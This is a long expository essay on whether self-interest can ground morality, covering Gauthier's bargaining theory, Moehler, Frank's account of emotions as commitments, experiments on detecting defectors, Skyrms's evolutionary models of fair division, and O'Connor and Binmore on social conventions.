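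Ann's minimum is 20 and her maximum is 80, so a share of 50 gives her a proportionate gain of 30/60, or one half. Ben's share of 70 also gives him one half. A person's proportionate gain and relative concession always add up to 1, so the new rule selects the same outcome as the old one, but the reasoning behind it is different. Moehler (2016), in *Orthodox rational choice contractarianism*, agrees with Gauthier that the standard theory of rational choice can't justify the principle.

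Gauthier's rational cooperators look for a Pareto-optimal outcome, but they still need a reason to choose one such outcome over another, since divisions of 75 and 45 and of 50 and 70 are both Pareto-optimal. Edward McClennen, who also rejected the standard theory, wanted rational people to choose the most egalitarian Pareto-optimal outcome, according to Virginia Tech's *Michael Moehler Publishes on the Nash Bargaining Solution* (2015). On a simple reading, that would give Ann and Ben 60 each.

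### People with nothing to offer

In Gauthier's theory, people owe one another moral treatment because they gain by cooperating. Suppose Ann can produce 100 alone and Carl, who is severely disabled, cannot add to it. Cooperation then produces no gain to divide, so Carl gets nothing. If caring for him would take 10 of Ann's 100, she does better without any agreement. Critics such as Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum find this unacceptable. The same reasoning threatens to exclude animals and the world's poorest people, as well as future generations, who can do nothing for people alive today.

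Gauthier acknowledged that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall "beyond the pale" of a morality based on mutual benefit. He also accepted that a rich man may feast while a poor woman starves at his gate, and that she may not even take the crumbs from his table if he would rather feed them to his birds.

In Carlsmith's harsher example, Big and Little can each create one happy day for themselves or two for the other person, so both gain by helping each other. But Big can also get three happy days by burning Little alive. Cooperating would get him two, so if he is an egoist, he has no reason to cooperate. If cooperating got him only 1.1 days, he would burn Little for 1.2. As Carlsmith reads Gauthier, the proviso doesn't help Little, because it applies only between people who intend to cooperate.

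Even useful people can lose their protection if they are easily fooled, because an egoist has no reason to be trustworthy toward someone who can't tell real trustworthiness from pretense.

Contractarians have tried to extend the bargain to the people it excludes. Lawrence Becker appeals to insurance. Accidents, illness and old age can disable anyone, so self-interested people have reason to support a system that looks after those who become disabled. This is a strong argument for much of the help that disabled people need, but it is weaker for people disabled from birth. Adults already know whether they were born disabled, so they can't insure themselves against it, though they might want the insurance for children they hope to have. Their reason would then be concern for their children, and Gauthier wanted an argument that didn't depend on that.

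Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis suggest that contract theorists should think less about bargaining and more about building trust. People with severe disabilities can take part in trusting relationships even if they produce nothing to trade, and everyone benefits from a society where the vulnerable can rely on others. This account describes a good society better than Gauthier's bargain does, but it gives an egoist a reason to be kind to Carl only if other people would trust the egoist less for being unkind. Some would, but people often trust a man who is honest with them even if he is careless with those who can't complain.

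Andrew Cohen argues that animals can have standing indirectly. They can't make agreements, but people who care about them can insist on protecting them as part of the agreement people make with one another. Cohen thinks the resulting duties can be owed to the animals themselves and be as strict as duties to people. That would protect dogs well, and perhaps whales. An animal that nobody cares about would have no protection, however much it could suffer. Little would be safe only if someone powerful enough to stop Big cared about him.

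### Moehler's narrower contract

Michael Moehler avoids some of these problems by limiting when the contract applies. In his theory, people who share a morality should follow it, whatever its rules on animals or disability. They need a purely self-interested agreement only when shared morality and every other peaceful way of resolving a conflict have failed and they face the threat of violence. Moehler argues that prudent people would then choose a principle that first meets everyone's basic needs, if resources allow, and divides the rest by bargaining power.

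Suppose that Ann's fallback is 20, Ben's is 10, and each needs 20 to survive. Nash's solution gives Ann 65 and Ben 55. Moehler's principle first raises Ben's fallback to 20 and then applies Nash's solution, so each gets 60. Moehler has no proviso to correct for Ann's earlier violence. He expects people to use whatever power they have, and his principle guarantees only that nobody has to bargain from below subsistence.

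He thinks even selfish people would want this guarantee. He assumes, as Hobbes did, that people are roughly equal by nature, so nobody can be sure of being the stronger party in every future conflict. Anyone who can't survive under the agreement will also take what they need by force, which would destroy the peace everyone wants. The guarantee has to apply before the bargaining starts, because otherwise the weakest people might never rise above subsistence or share in the growing benefits of peace.

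Messina and Wiens (2020), in *Morals From Rationality Alone*, doubt that instrumental rationality leads to Moehler's principle. They model the conflict as a repeated game in which two people can settle on giving everything to one of them, giving everything to the other, or following the principle. If they don't settle on the same option, they fight, which wastes some of the goods and divides the rest according to their strength. Messina and Wiens conclude that Moehler's principle is the only rational choice if one adds assumptions that go beyond the standard conception of rationality.

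Gauthier needs them because rational people can settle on an unequal division. If two people fighting over 120 would destroy 20 and end up with 50 each, both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 50. If each expects the other to insist on a division of 52 and 68, it is rational for both to accept it.

Moehler replies that he never meant to derive morality from rational choice theory alone. His argument also relies on Hobbes's view of human beings, including their rough equality and their overriding interest in lasting peace. He admits that without such assumptions, rational choice theory supports several bargaining principles and can't conclusively establish one over the others. This is a fair defense of his theory, but it gives no reason to accept the principle to someone who doesn't fit Hobbes's description. A person powerful enough never to fear being the weaker party doesn't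 need the guarantee and would have to give something up for it.

### What people think of rational bargains

Even if self-interest can't fully determine the terms, a theory of bargaining might still describe how people make moral judgments. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues propose that people try to work out what everyone affected would agree to. Actual negotiation takes too much time and effort, so people usually rely on shortcuts. They imagine what the other person would say, follow the precedent of earlier agreements, or apply general rules that save them from bargaining again. "Resource-rational" means that they balance a method's accuracy against the effort it takes.

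In one experiment, Levine and other colleagues described a person who could earn a large sum by painting a neighbor's house blue while the neighbor was out of reach. Participants found this permissible if a large enough share of the money went to the neighbor, presumably because the neighbor would then have agreed. The idea of an imagined bargain fit their judgments better than models that used only fixed rules or total welfare.

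Bargaining also differs from maximizing total welfare. Levine and colleagues imagine dividing ten tokens that are worth $1 each to one person and $2 each to another. Giving all ten to the second person would produce the largest total, $20, but the first person would never agree. Nash's solution gives each person five tokens, for a total of $15, and Levine and colleagues think most people would find this fairer.

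Levine and colleagues admit that the theory has trouble with exploitation. If a worker accepts a miserable wage because he has no better option, both he and his employer gain, and Nash's solution predicts terms that favor the employer. Many people still think the arrangement is wrong. Levine and colleagues suggest that people may be applying rules that would suit a whole society, in which someone who has the advantage today may not have it tomorrow. People may also extend habits from ordinary cooperation to cases where they have nothing to gain, as when a shopkeeper is as polite to a passing tourist as to a regular customer.

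In *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, a 2026 commentary on the theory, Malter and Metcalfe asked people about two outcomes that were rational in Nash's sense. More than 80% of participants judged one of them immoral. "Immoral" was also the most common answer for the other, though not a majority. Two scenarios are too few to show how often people object to rational bargains, and Levine and colleagues had already conceded that they sometimes do. But the result is strong evidence that people don't consider an outcome moral simply because rational bargainers would accept it.

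Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, argue that a complete theory has to consider whether the existing distribution of resources and power is just, as well as what people would accept given that distribution. They also point out that negotiators overestimate how fair their own positions are and how much others will agree with them, so an imagined bargain is likely to favor the person imagining it. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that the theory can't easily explain people's moral judgments about animals and future generations, who can't bargain.

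Gauthier could reply that he never promised to match ordinary opinion, and that a self-interested person can't learn from a survey what she has reason to do. He could also say that Nash's solution uses people's fallbacks whatever their origin, while the proviso corrects those that result from force. But the proviso would help the exploited worker only if his employer had caused his poverty. An employer who merely found him poor satisfies the proviso and can offer him the same wage.

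## Robert Frank on emotions as commitments

Gauthier's argument works only if honest people recognize one another more often than cheats fool them, but he said little about how they would do it. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions make it possible. He argued that guilt and anger change what a person will do and that other people can partly detect these feelings, so an honest person gains partners whom a calculating person loses.

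### Guilt, anger and blushing

Frank built on Schelling's work on commitment. A commitment makes a later act credible to others because it removes or penalizes the alternatives. One of Schelling's examples is a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that she will go to the police. She would gladly promise to stay silent, but he knows that she will have no reason to keep the promise once she is free. Schelling suggested that she confess to a terrible crime so that the kidnapper could testify against her, but Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* points out that few kidnap victims have anything bad enough to confess.

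Frank thought emotions can do the same job in ordinary life. Suppose two friends want to open a restaurant, with one cooking and the other keeping the books. The cook could exaggerate the cost of food, and the bookkeeper could falsify the accounts. If each would feel too guilty to cheat and can tell that the other would too, they can go ahead. Two people without a conscience would have to give up the idea.

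Anger makes retaliation credible in a similar way. Recovering a stolen bicycle may take more time than the bicycle is worth, so a calculating owner lets it go, and thieves who know this are not deterred. An owner with a temper goes after the thief anyway, so thieves who know about her temper leave her bicycle alone.

Emotions have to be visible to others to work as commitments. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) gives the example of blushing, which may expose a lie and embarrass the liar. But where people need to trust one another, being known as a blusher can be a great advantage.

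People give too much weight to immediate rewards, and guilt can keep them honest because they feel it at the moment of temptation, when the long run is easy to ignore. A farsighted person might not need guilt, since honesty usually benefits people eventually. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, suggests that impatience may have been useful in other situations, so selection added a feeling to restrain it instead of replacing it with foresight. He also thinks Frank underrates calculation, because people do respond to the chance of being caught.

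### Why cheats survive

Frank used a simple model to explain why honest people and cheats coexist. Suppose that a share *h* of the population are cooperators, the rest are defectors, and the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. Anyone can inspect a possible partner's character at a cost of 0.5, and inspection always reveals the truth. Cooperators who inspect pair with each other and get 3, or 2.5 after paying the cost. The defectors have to deal with one another and get 1. A cooperator who doesn't inspect averages 3*h*, as she would under random pairing. Inspecting is therefore worthwhile if

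2.5 > 3*h*, or *h* < 5/6.

When the share of cooperators, *h*, is below 5/6, cooperators earn 2.5 and defectors earn 1, so *h* grows. Above 5/6, cooperators stop inspecting and earn at most 3, while defectors average 1 + 4*h*, which is more than 4.3. The share of defectors then grows until inspection is worthwhile again. The population settles at five cooperators for every defector.

*Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) describes the same pattern among impostors in general. If people always investigate and usually detect impostors, trying to be one may not be worthwhile. But if impostors are rare, people have little reason to investigate.

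The proportion of cooperators to defectors depends on the cost of inspection. If inspecting costs *c*, cooperators stop inspecting when their share of the population, *h*, reaches 1 − *c*/3, so a cost of 1 would leave a third of the population defecting. If inspecting costs more than 2, cooperators earn less than 1 even when they find one another, and they die out.

In Gauthier's model, cooperation was worthwhile only if cooperators were common enough. In Frank's, even a few can prosper, because they can seek one another out instead of dealing with whomever they meet. This depends on the cost of inspection staying at 0.5 however rare cooperators are. If each inspection covers only one person, a cooperator needs 1/*h* inspections on average to find a partner, and she earns 3 − 0.5/*h*. That is more than the defectors' 1 only if *h* is greater than 1/4, so a small group of cooperators would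 disappear. If they started above a quarter, their share would settle at about 79%.

In the original version, cooperators and defectors do equally well once their proportions are stable. When the share of cooperators, *h*, is 5/6, a cooperator gets 2.5 whether or not she inspects. If cooperators inspect 55% of the time, a defector meets one who doesn't inspect 5/6 × 45% = 37.5% of the time and gets 5. Otherwise he gets 1, so his average is also 2.5. Frank's model therefore explains how honesty can survive, but a newcomer who cared only about payoffs would have no reason to prefer it to cheating.

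### Can people spot a defector?

In 1993 Frank published an experiment with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan that tested whether people can tell who will cooperate. They put 99 students into groups of three strangers. Each group talked for 30 minutes, knowing that each member would then play a one-time Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two. The payoffs were $3 for defecting on a cooperator, $2 for mutual cooperation, $1 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating with a defector. The students could promise to cooperate, but nothing enforced the promises. Each student also predicted what the other two would do, which gave 198 predictions.

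The students cooperated 74% of the time. Those whom others expected to cooperate did so 81% of the time, and those whom others expected to defect defected 57% of the time, more than double the overall defection rate of 26%. The predictions were clearly better than chance. But they were right only 76% of the time, and predicting cooperation every time would have been right 74% of the time. The figures also imply that the students failed to predict about 60% of the defections.

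That is not accurate enough for Gauthier's constrained maximizers, who must recognize one another at least twice as often as defectors fool them. The experiment's payoffs give the same requirement. If defectors fool cooperators 60% of the time, even cooperators who always recognized one another would do so only 1.7 times as often as they were fooled.

Later experiments have mostly confirmed that people have some ability to predict defection. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports three new studies and combines them with the 1993 experiment and two others. It measures accuracy by an odds ratio, which divides the odds that someone predicts cooperation from a cooperator by the odds that they predict it from a defector. A ratio of 1 means guessing. The first new study found no ability, with a ratio of 0.9, while the other two gave 2.2 and 4.0. The combined estimate was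 2.2, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 3.6. At that ratio, people who expected cooperation from 80% of cooperators would also expect it from about 65% of defectors.

In all these studies, the participants knew that they were going to play. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes and only then told them about the game. The students cooperated 66% of the time. They correctly guessed how others had treated them 109 times out of 206, and chance alone would have produced about 108. Of their guesses, 87% matched their own choice toward the same person, so they seem to have assumed that others would do as they did.

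This result damages Frank's argument less than it seems to, because someone chatting about his course has no lie to blush about, unlike a student who promises to cooperate while planning to defect. But people often choose friends and business partners long before there is anything specific to lie about, when signs of guilt would not help them much.

Predicting defection is also not enough to make honesty profitable. In *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005), the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher found that people predicted their partners' choices better than chance, but selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators. They concluded that selection would favor the selfish. The title refers to an idea from biology in which altruists share a visible feature, such as a green beard, and help only others who have it.

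Frank (2005) replied in the same issue. He had proposed that economists may explain behavior by tastes other than self-interest only if those tastes plausibly don't make it harder for people to acquire resources in competitive environments. By that standard, it matters a great deal whether honest people earn as much as others. The low accuracy in the 1993 experiment makes Fehr and Fischbacher's result unsurprising for games in which people can't refuse to play. Frank's model is about people who can choose partners, and it does better when they can refuse to play.

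### Mimics and rational egoists

If honest-looking people attract partners, selection should also favor cheats who look honest. Frank answers that emotions are hard to fake, which is why people rely on them. Collins doubts this, since many psychopaths appear trustworthy. Similarly, after accounting for students' own choices, Manson and colleagues found that students were more likely to expect cooperation from people with higher scores for psychopathic traits.

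Manson and colleagues also point out that a signal that is hard to fake now may not stay that way, because any mutation that let defectors display it as easily as cooperators do would eventually spread. Cooperators could then get better at detecting fakes, and the two sides might go on adapting to each other indefinitely.

That kind of arms race may be enough for Frank's purposes. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, argue that neither committed people nor pretenders can take over completely. If everyone is truly committed, people who only pretend to be will spread. If nobody is, a few people whom others can recognize as committed will do better than the rest. Committed people don't have to be recognized every time, as long as their commitment gets them better treatment often enough to make up for what they lose by it.

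The philosopher Alejandro Rosas raises a different difficulty, about choice instead of natural selection. In *Rationality and Deceit*, he argues that rational egoism cannot make people moral, because a rational egoist would rather deceive. An egoist who could choose his own feelings would not want a conscience, but would want to blush convincingly without feeling guilty. Rosas thus answers no to the question in the title of Frank's 1987 paper, which is whether a self-interested person would choose to have a conscience.

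One reply is that nobody gets this choice. People acquire their emotions from their genes and upbringing, and someone who blushes when he lies can't get rid of the guilt and still blush. Like Gauthier's reply about pretense, though, this gives a skilled liar no reason to be honest.

In *Beyond the Sociobiological Dilemma*, Rosas rejects the idea that morality must be either egoistic calculation or an altruism that selection could not favor. Genuine concern for others may have helped the people who felt it to reproduce. They would then have benefited from their concern without having chosen it for the benefits.

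### Trust and threats

Most evolutionary models of cooperation use the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Akdeniz and van Veelen think that games in which one player moves first explain human morality better. In their version of the trust game, the first player has 3 euros and can keep them or send them to a second player. If she sends them, they double to 6, and the second player decides how much to return. A selfish second player would return nothing, so the first player keeps her money and the second gets nothing. If the second player is committed to returning 4 euros, and the first player knows it, she sends the money and ends up with 4 euros, while he ends up with 2. The commitment therefore leaves him 2 euros better off, even though returning the money costs him 4.

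The ultimatum game works by the same mechanism, with a less attractive result. One player proposes how to split 4 euros, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who would accept anything gets 1 euro or less. One who is committed to rejecting less than 2 gets 2, if the proposer knows about her commitment. The commitment only moves money from the proposer to her, and she could also use it to demand 3. Akdeniz and van Veelen compare her to a mafia boss who kills people for bringing him envelopes that are too light.

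Some evidence suggests that people have commitments of this kind. Responders reject fewer low offers when a computer makes them, as one would expect if rejection comes from anger at a person. People who saw only photographs of responders, taken before the experiment, could guess better than chance who had rejected an unfair offer. Akdeniz and van Veelen also describe an experiment in which one player could invest 60 kronor, which then became 100, and a second player proposed how to divide the 100. More people invested when the first player could threaten to reject a low offer, and even more did when the second player could make promises, which the second players kept.

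These findings don't prove that commitment is the explanation, because people may behave in one-time games as they have learned to behave in repeated ones. Akdeniz and van Veelen reply that participants distinguish quite accurately between games that are likely to continue and games that aren't. Akdeniz and van Veelen mostly set aside how evolution made commitment possible, and argue from people's behavior that it must have.

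They also use the idea to explain why people care about sincerity. If two friends each have an even chance of getting 3 or 0, and a lucky friend can help an unlucky one so that both have 2, then friends who always help average 1.75 and friends who never help average 1.5. But when only one is lucky, she would do better that time by keeping her 3. Each therefore wants a friend who truly cares about her, because one who helps only when it benefits him won't help when she is unlucky.

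### Cooperating without looking

A friend who asks how much trouble it will be before agreeing to help gets less credit than one who agrees at once. According to slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, ordinary reciprocity can't explain this, because both friends help and reciprocity depends on what people do, not on how they decide.

*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) explains it with a game. In each round, the first player can find out how much he would gain by defecting before he decides whether to cooperate. The second player sees whether he looked and what he did, and then decides whether to continue the relationship. Let *a* be what the first player gets from each round of cooperation and *w* the chance of another round. Suppose that the temptation to defect is low (*c*ₗ) with probability *p* and high (*c*ₕ) otherwise. If the second player leaves anyone who looks,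 it is in the first player's interest to cooperate without looking when

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *pc*ₗ + (1 − *p*)*c*ₕ.

The left side is the value of the whole relationship, and the right side is the average temptation.

Suppose that *a* is 3 and *w* is 0.9, so the relationship is worth 30. The temptation is 5 nine times out of ten and 100 one time in ten. Its average is 14.5, which is less than 30, so someone who doesn't look at the temptation does better to cooperate. Someone who looks will cooperate until he sees 100 and then take it. If the second player gains 3 from each round of cooperation but loses 50 when he defects, she loses an average of 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 3 = 2.3 per round with a partner who looks. She does better to leave him, even if he has cooperated every time so far.

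Hume's sensible knave looks, since he checks whether each occasion is an exception. The model gives him a selfish reason to stop checking, as long as his partners can tell whether he has stopped. If he can look in secret, he can cooperate until he sees the 100 and then take it, so the argument depends on detection as much as Frank's does. Still, it is often easier to notice that someone is weighing up an offer than to judge his character, because he hesitates or asks questions. The same idea may explain why people distrust a spouse who thinks carefully about whether to have an affair, even if he decides against it.

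### Why morality feels like an outside demand

People could be committed to honesty by having a strong taste for it, but moral demands don't usually feel like tastes. In one experiment, children aged four to six often agreed that grapes might be yummy only "for some people", but not that an action such as monkeys helping one another might be good only for some. In *A commitment account of norm externalisation*, Khan (2025) calls a norm externalized if people experience it as imposed from outside and applying to everyone.

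In 2018, the philosopher Kyle Stanford proposed an explanation for externalization, our tendency to experience moral norms as demands on everyone. Suppose Sandy takes good care of her children only because she wants to. She might not mind that Danny neglects his, and might trust him in ways that leave her open to exploitation. If she instead experiences caring for children as a demand on everyone, the same attitude controls how she behaves and whom she chooses as a partner, so both change together if she later adopts a stricter norm. Stanford thinks externalization evolved because this link kept cooperators dealing with one another as their norms changed.

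Khan argues that Stanford left out a step, because Sandy benefits only if other people know what she thinks. Khan proposes that stating a moral view in public is a commitment. If Sandy tells her friend Betty that Danny was wrong to leave his baby alone, doing the same later will damage her own reputation.

Khan illustrates the effect with a stag hunt. Two hunters get 3 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts hare gets 2 if the other hunts stag and 1 if the other also hunts hare. A lone stag hunter gets nothing. Hunting hare is safer for Sandy, one of the hunters, if she doubts that her partner will hunt stag. But suppose she has publicly condemned people who abandon a hunt, and the damage to her reputation from doing so herself would lower her payoff by 2. Hunting hare would then give her 0 or −1, so stag is her best choice whatever her partner does, and her partner can rely on her.

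It might be enough for Sandy to dislike child neglect whoever commits it, without thinking of the norm as objective. Khan agrees that cooperators could be brought together in other ways, and says the aim is to explain the experience people actually have. That aim is fair, but showing that externalization would be useful does not show that selection produced it for this use.

Khan relies mainly on reputation because people can lie about their moral views. This avoids Frank's problem with mimics but brings back Hobbes's problem with the secret Foole, since announcing a norm gives Sandy no selfish reason to follow it when nobody will find out. She may follow it anyway if she sincerely experiences it as an outside demand, but then her motive differs from the one the theory uses to explain why people announce their norms.

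### Having a conscience and acting on it

Frank's theory gives many people a reason to be glad they have a conscience. Whether it also gives them a reason for each honest act depends on their conscience. A cook whose guilt would outweigh the gain from cheating has reason to be honest even when nobody would find out, as Hume's honest people do.

Now suppose that after the restaurant opens, someone offers the cook a pill that removes guilt for an evening. If all he wants is to avoid feeling guilty, he should take the pill and cheat. His conscience won him the partnership, but that is no reason to refuse now that he has it. Parfit's objection to Gauthier therefore also applies to Frank's theory. If the cook cares about his partner, however, the pill has no appeal, because he does not want her to lose her money and the pill would not prevent that. He would have this reason to be honest even if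 his concern for her had never won him anyone's trust.

The same objection applies to anger. If a proposer offers 1 euro in the ultimatum game despite the responder's temper, her anger has already failed to deter him, and rejecting the offer costs her a euro. If the usefulness of her temper made rejecting the offer rational, the mafia boss's murders would be rational too, since fear keeps his other victims paying.

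## Dividing a cake: how fair shares can evolve

Ann and Ben could rationally have settled on almost any division of their 120, yet people sharing a windfall usually split it equally. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), Brian Skyrms tries to explain this by asking which ways of dividing things would spread through a population, instead of which ones a rational person would choose.

Skyrms imagines two people dividing a chocolate cake to which neither has a special claim. As in Ann and Ben's bargain, each writes down a demand and gets it if the two demands add up to no more than the whole. If they add up to more, a referee eats the cake. Skyrms expects almost everyone to ask for half. When Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen had people divide a dollar, all of them agreed to split it equally.

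Here too, every pair of positive demands that adds up to the whole is a Nash equilibrium, and rational players may not reach one. *Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms 1999) describes a case in which Jack demands 90% because he thinks Jill will ask for only 10%, while Jill demands 75% because she thinks Jack will ask for 25%. Both reason correctly from mistaken beliefs, but their demands add up to more than the whole, so neither gets anything.

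A veil of ignorance doesn't settle the matter either. In roughly the economist John Harsanyi's version of the veil, Ann and Ben have to agree on two shares before a coin toss decides who gets which. If Ann cares only about how much cake she gets on average, a split of 99% and 1% is as good for her as an equal one, because both average 50%. Rawls has people guard against the worst outcome, so they choose equal shares. Skyrms asks why both should be so pessimistic, when an unequal split can't turn out badly for both.

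### Modest, fair and greedy people

Skyrms simplifies the game to three demands: a third (modest), a half (fair) and two thirds (greedy). Individuals in a large population pair off at random, and each makes the same demand every time. The table shows what the person on the left gets.

| | Modest partner | Fair partner | Greedy partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Modest** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Fair** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
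| **Greedy** | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Skyrms uses replicator dynamics, a standard model of how the proportions of different types change. If *x* is the share of the population making a particular demand, *U* the average payoff of that demand and *Ū* the average payoff of the whole population, then

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*U* − *Ū*).

Demands become more common when they do better than average and rarer when they do worse. Biologists introduced the formula as a model of reproduction, but theorists have also derived it from models in which people imitate others who do well. The cake can therefore represent offspring or any kind of success that people copy.

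If everyone demands half, each person gets 1/2. A few modest newcomers who demand 1/3 would get only that, and a few greedy ones who demand 2/3 would get nothing, so both would die out. Neither of the other demands is stable in this way. A greedy newcomer among modest people gets 2/3 while they get 1/3, and a modest newcomer among greedy people gets 1/3 while they get nothing. Skyrms calls this the "Darwinian veil of ignorance". It doesn't matter which individual makes a demand, so a demand that becomes universal has to do well against itself, and 1/2 is the largest share that two people can both have.

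But a mixed population can also be stable. Suppose half the population is modest and half is greedy. Modest people always get 1/3. Greedy people get 2/3 half the time and nothing otherwise, so they also average 1/3. A fair newcomer gets 1/2 from modest partners and nothing from greedy ones, an average of 1/4, and dies out. If greedy people become slightly more common, they meet fewer modest partners and average less than 1/3, so their share of the population falls back to half. This population wastes a third of its cake, because greedy pairs get nothing and modest pairs leave some uneaten. Everyone would get 1/2 if everyone were fair, but a few fair people can't spread in this population.

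The outcome depends on the initial mix of types. If the three types are equally common, greedy people average 2/9 of the cake while the others average 1/3. As greedy people become rarer, fair people do better than modest ones and take over. If the population starts out 50% modest, 40% greedy and 10% fair, fair people average 0.3 while the others average 1/3, and fairness disappears.

### Strangers and neighbors

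Alexander and Skyrms simulated the division of ten dimes, starting from 100,000 random mixtures of demands. Equal division evolved in 62,209 runs, and in versions with coarser or finer demands it evolved 57% to 63% of the time. Nearly three quarters of the other runs ended in the mildest unequal mixture, in which some people demand four dimes and others six. Selection among strangers makes equal division the most likely result, but it doesn't explain equal division well if it fails to produce it more than a third of the time.

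Occasional mistakes or experiments can move a population to equal division, but very slowly. The economist Peyton Young showed that as mistakes become rarer, the proportion of time that a population spends at equal division approaches one. But in a population of 10,000, two thirds might demand four dimes and a third demand six. Demanding five would be worth more than demanding four only if fewer than a fifth demanded six, so 1,334 of the people demanding six would have to try demanding five at the same time.

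Assortative matching works much better. Suppose someone whose type makes up a share *x* of the population meets her own type with probability *x* + *e*(1 − *x*), where *e* measures how far pairing departs from chance. When *e* is 1/5, greedy people meet one another more often, so the unequal mixture now balances at 5/8 modest and 3/8 greedy. A fair newcomer meets her own type a fifth of the time and modest people half the time, so she averages 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.35, more than the 1/3 that the others average. Skyrms shows in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models* that equal division then takes over from any starting point that includes some fair people. The result holds for any process in which demands that do better than average become more common, even if it doesn't follow the replicator formula exactly.

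In a second model, which did not assume that like meets like, Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 individuals on a square grid. Each divided ten dimes with each of its eight nearest neighbors, then copied the most successful neighbor if that neighbor had done better. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 generations on average, compared with 46 in the model with strangers. The exceptions all began with fewer than 17 people demanding half. When they kept the imitation but gave everyone eight random partners in each generation, equal division took over in only about 68% of runs, so the higher rate depended on interacting with neighbors.

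The reason can be seen at the edge of a patch of fair people. Someone just inside it collects five dimes from each of her eight neighbors, 40 in total. Someone just outside it who demands six gets nothing from the three fair people she faces and at most 30 from the other five. She does worse than her fair neighbors, so she copies them and the patch grows. Someone demanding nine could get 45 from five neighbors who each demand one, and others would copy her, but the copies would then get nothing from one another. Alexander and Skyrms conclude that "justice is contagious".

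### Why should like meet like?

In *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, D'Arms, Batterman and Górny (1998) object that Skyrms had no good reason to assume that every type tends to meet its own kind. This may happen with genetic tendencies, since relatives can share them and live near one another, but Skyrms wanted his explanation to cover learning and culture too. If people can influence whom they meet, only fair people gain by seeking out their own type, because modest people do equally well with anyone and greedy people would rather avoid one another.

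If only fair people seek out their own type, the unequal mixture stays at half modest and half greedy. With *e* at 1/5, a fair newcomer meets her own type a fifth of the time and modest people two fifths of the time. She averages 0.3, which is no longer enough for fairness to spread. D'Arms and colleagues found in their simulations that the unequal outcome returned. When greedy people also avoided one another, the range of starting points that led to that outcome grew by about two thirds, and it grew by another 13% when choosing partners lowered payoffs.

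Skyrms replied that his models do not tell the whole story of the equal split but "begin that story." He also suspected that more effective sorting would make the unequal mixture unstable again. He is right, at least when only fair people sort themselves, since a fair newcomer then averages more than 1/3 once *e* is greater than 1/3. The grid is a better reply, because there the sorting results from people living near and learning from one another. But it covers only people who stay put and copy their neighbors, so the original objection still applies to people who can choose whom to deal with.

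D'Arms and colleagues also doubt that many real divisions involve a referee, as the cake game does. They allow that the game may describe the many cases where a good spoils, or an opportunity passes, while people argue over shares. Skyrms (1999), in *Reply to critics*, considers the game at least as important as the Prisoner's Dilemma for a theory of the social contract. But people could habitually demand half without believing that half is just. Volkov, in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, responds to the complaint that modelers never specify what such simulations explain by arguing that they can explain moral emotions. The cake model would then also need to explain how demanding half leads to a feeling such as resentment toward a partner who asks for more.

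### Visible groups

All these models leave out the recognizable groups, such as genders or races, that exist in real societies. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, surveys models that include such groups and let people treat members of another group differently from their own.

Suppose that greens and yellows divide a resource worth 10 and can demand 3, 5 or 7. Within each group, evolution works as before. Between the groups there are three stable conventions: both demand 5, greens demand 7 and yellows 3, or the reverse. The unequal conventions no longer waste anything, because a green always knows what a yellow will demand. Among strangers, fairness had an advantage because only equal demands reliably fitted together. It loses that advantage when people can use group membership to coordinate on unequal shares.

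Such a convention is hard to escape. If yellows demand 7, a green who asks for 3 gets it, and one who asks for 5 gets nothing. Greens do better by asking for 5 only when more than 60% of yellows have stopped demanding 7. O'Connor concludes that moral education may change little unless many people change their demands together, which may be why social change so often involves protest.

Neither group has to be stronger or more selfish for this to happen, but an imbalance makes it more likely. If yellows lose less when bargaining fails, they have less reason to settle for 3, so they adopt low demands more slowly and tend to end up with more. Group size can matter too. In a population that is 90% yellow and pairs off at random, a green meets yellows nine times out of ten and a yellow meets greens only one time in ten, so greens learn how to deal with yellows much faster. Greens often learn to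 make the safe demand of 3, and yellows then learn to take advantage of it.

The results depend on the model. When Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young simulated two groups whose members chose their best reply to the demands they remembered, the groups reached equal division more often than not, though they regularly reached unequal conventions too. Inequality also depends on people being unable to change groups. If greens get less and can pass as yellows, they will do so until the distinction no longer matters. O'Connor's conclusion that we should normally expect unfairness depends on fixed groups and unequal power being common in real societies, and there is strong evidence that they are.

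### Repeated sharing and free choice of partners

In *Natural Justice* (2005), which Binmore (2006) summarizes, Ken Binmore treats social life as a repeated game with infinitely many efficient equilibria. He argues that fairness norms evolved because they let people settle on one of these equilibria without conflict. *The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007) traces the norms to food sharing, which insures animals against hunger. Hunters who agree to share before a hunt do not know who will be lucky, so their situation is much like Rawls's veil of ignorance, except that their ignorance is real. Binmore thinks that all humans share this way of thinking about fairness, but that each culture has its own standard for comparing one person's gains with another's.

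On this account, fairness never requires a sacrifice overall, because it selects only among arrangements that people already have reason to keep while others keep them. In *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, the economist Herbert Gintis objects that people are not the self-regarding creatures Binmore describes, because evolution has emotionally disposed them to reciprocity and altruism within their groups. If Gintis is right, many people would share even when nobody could punish them for refusing.

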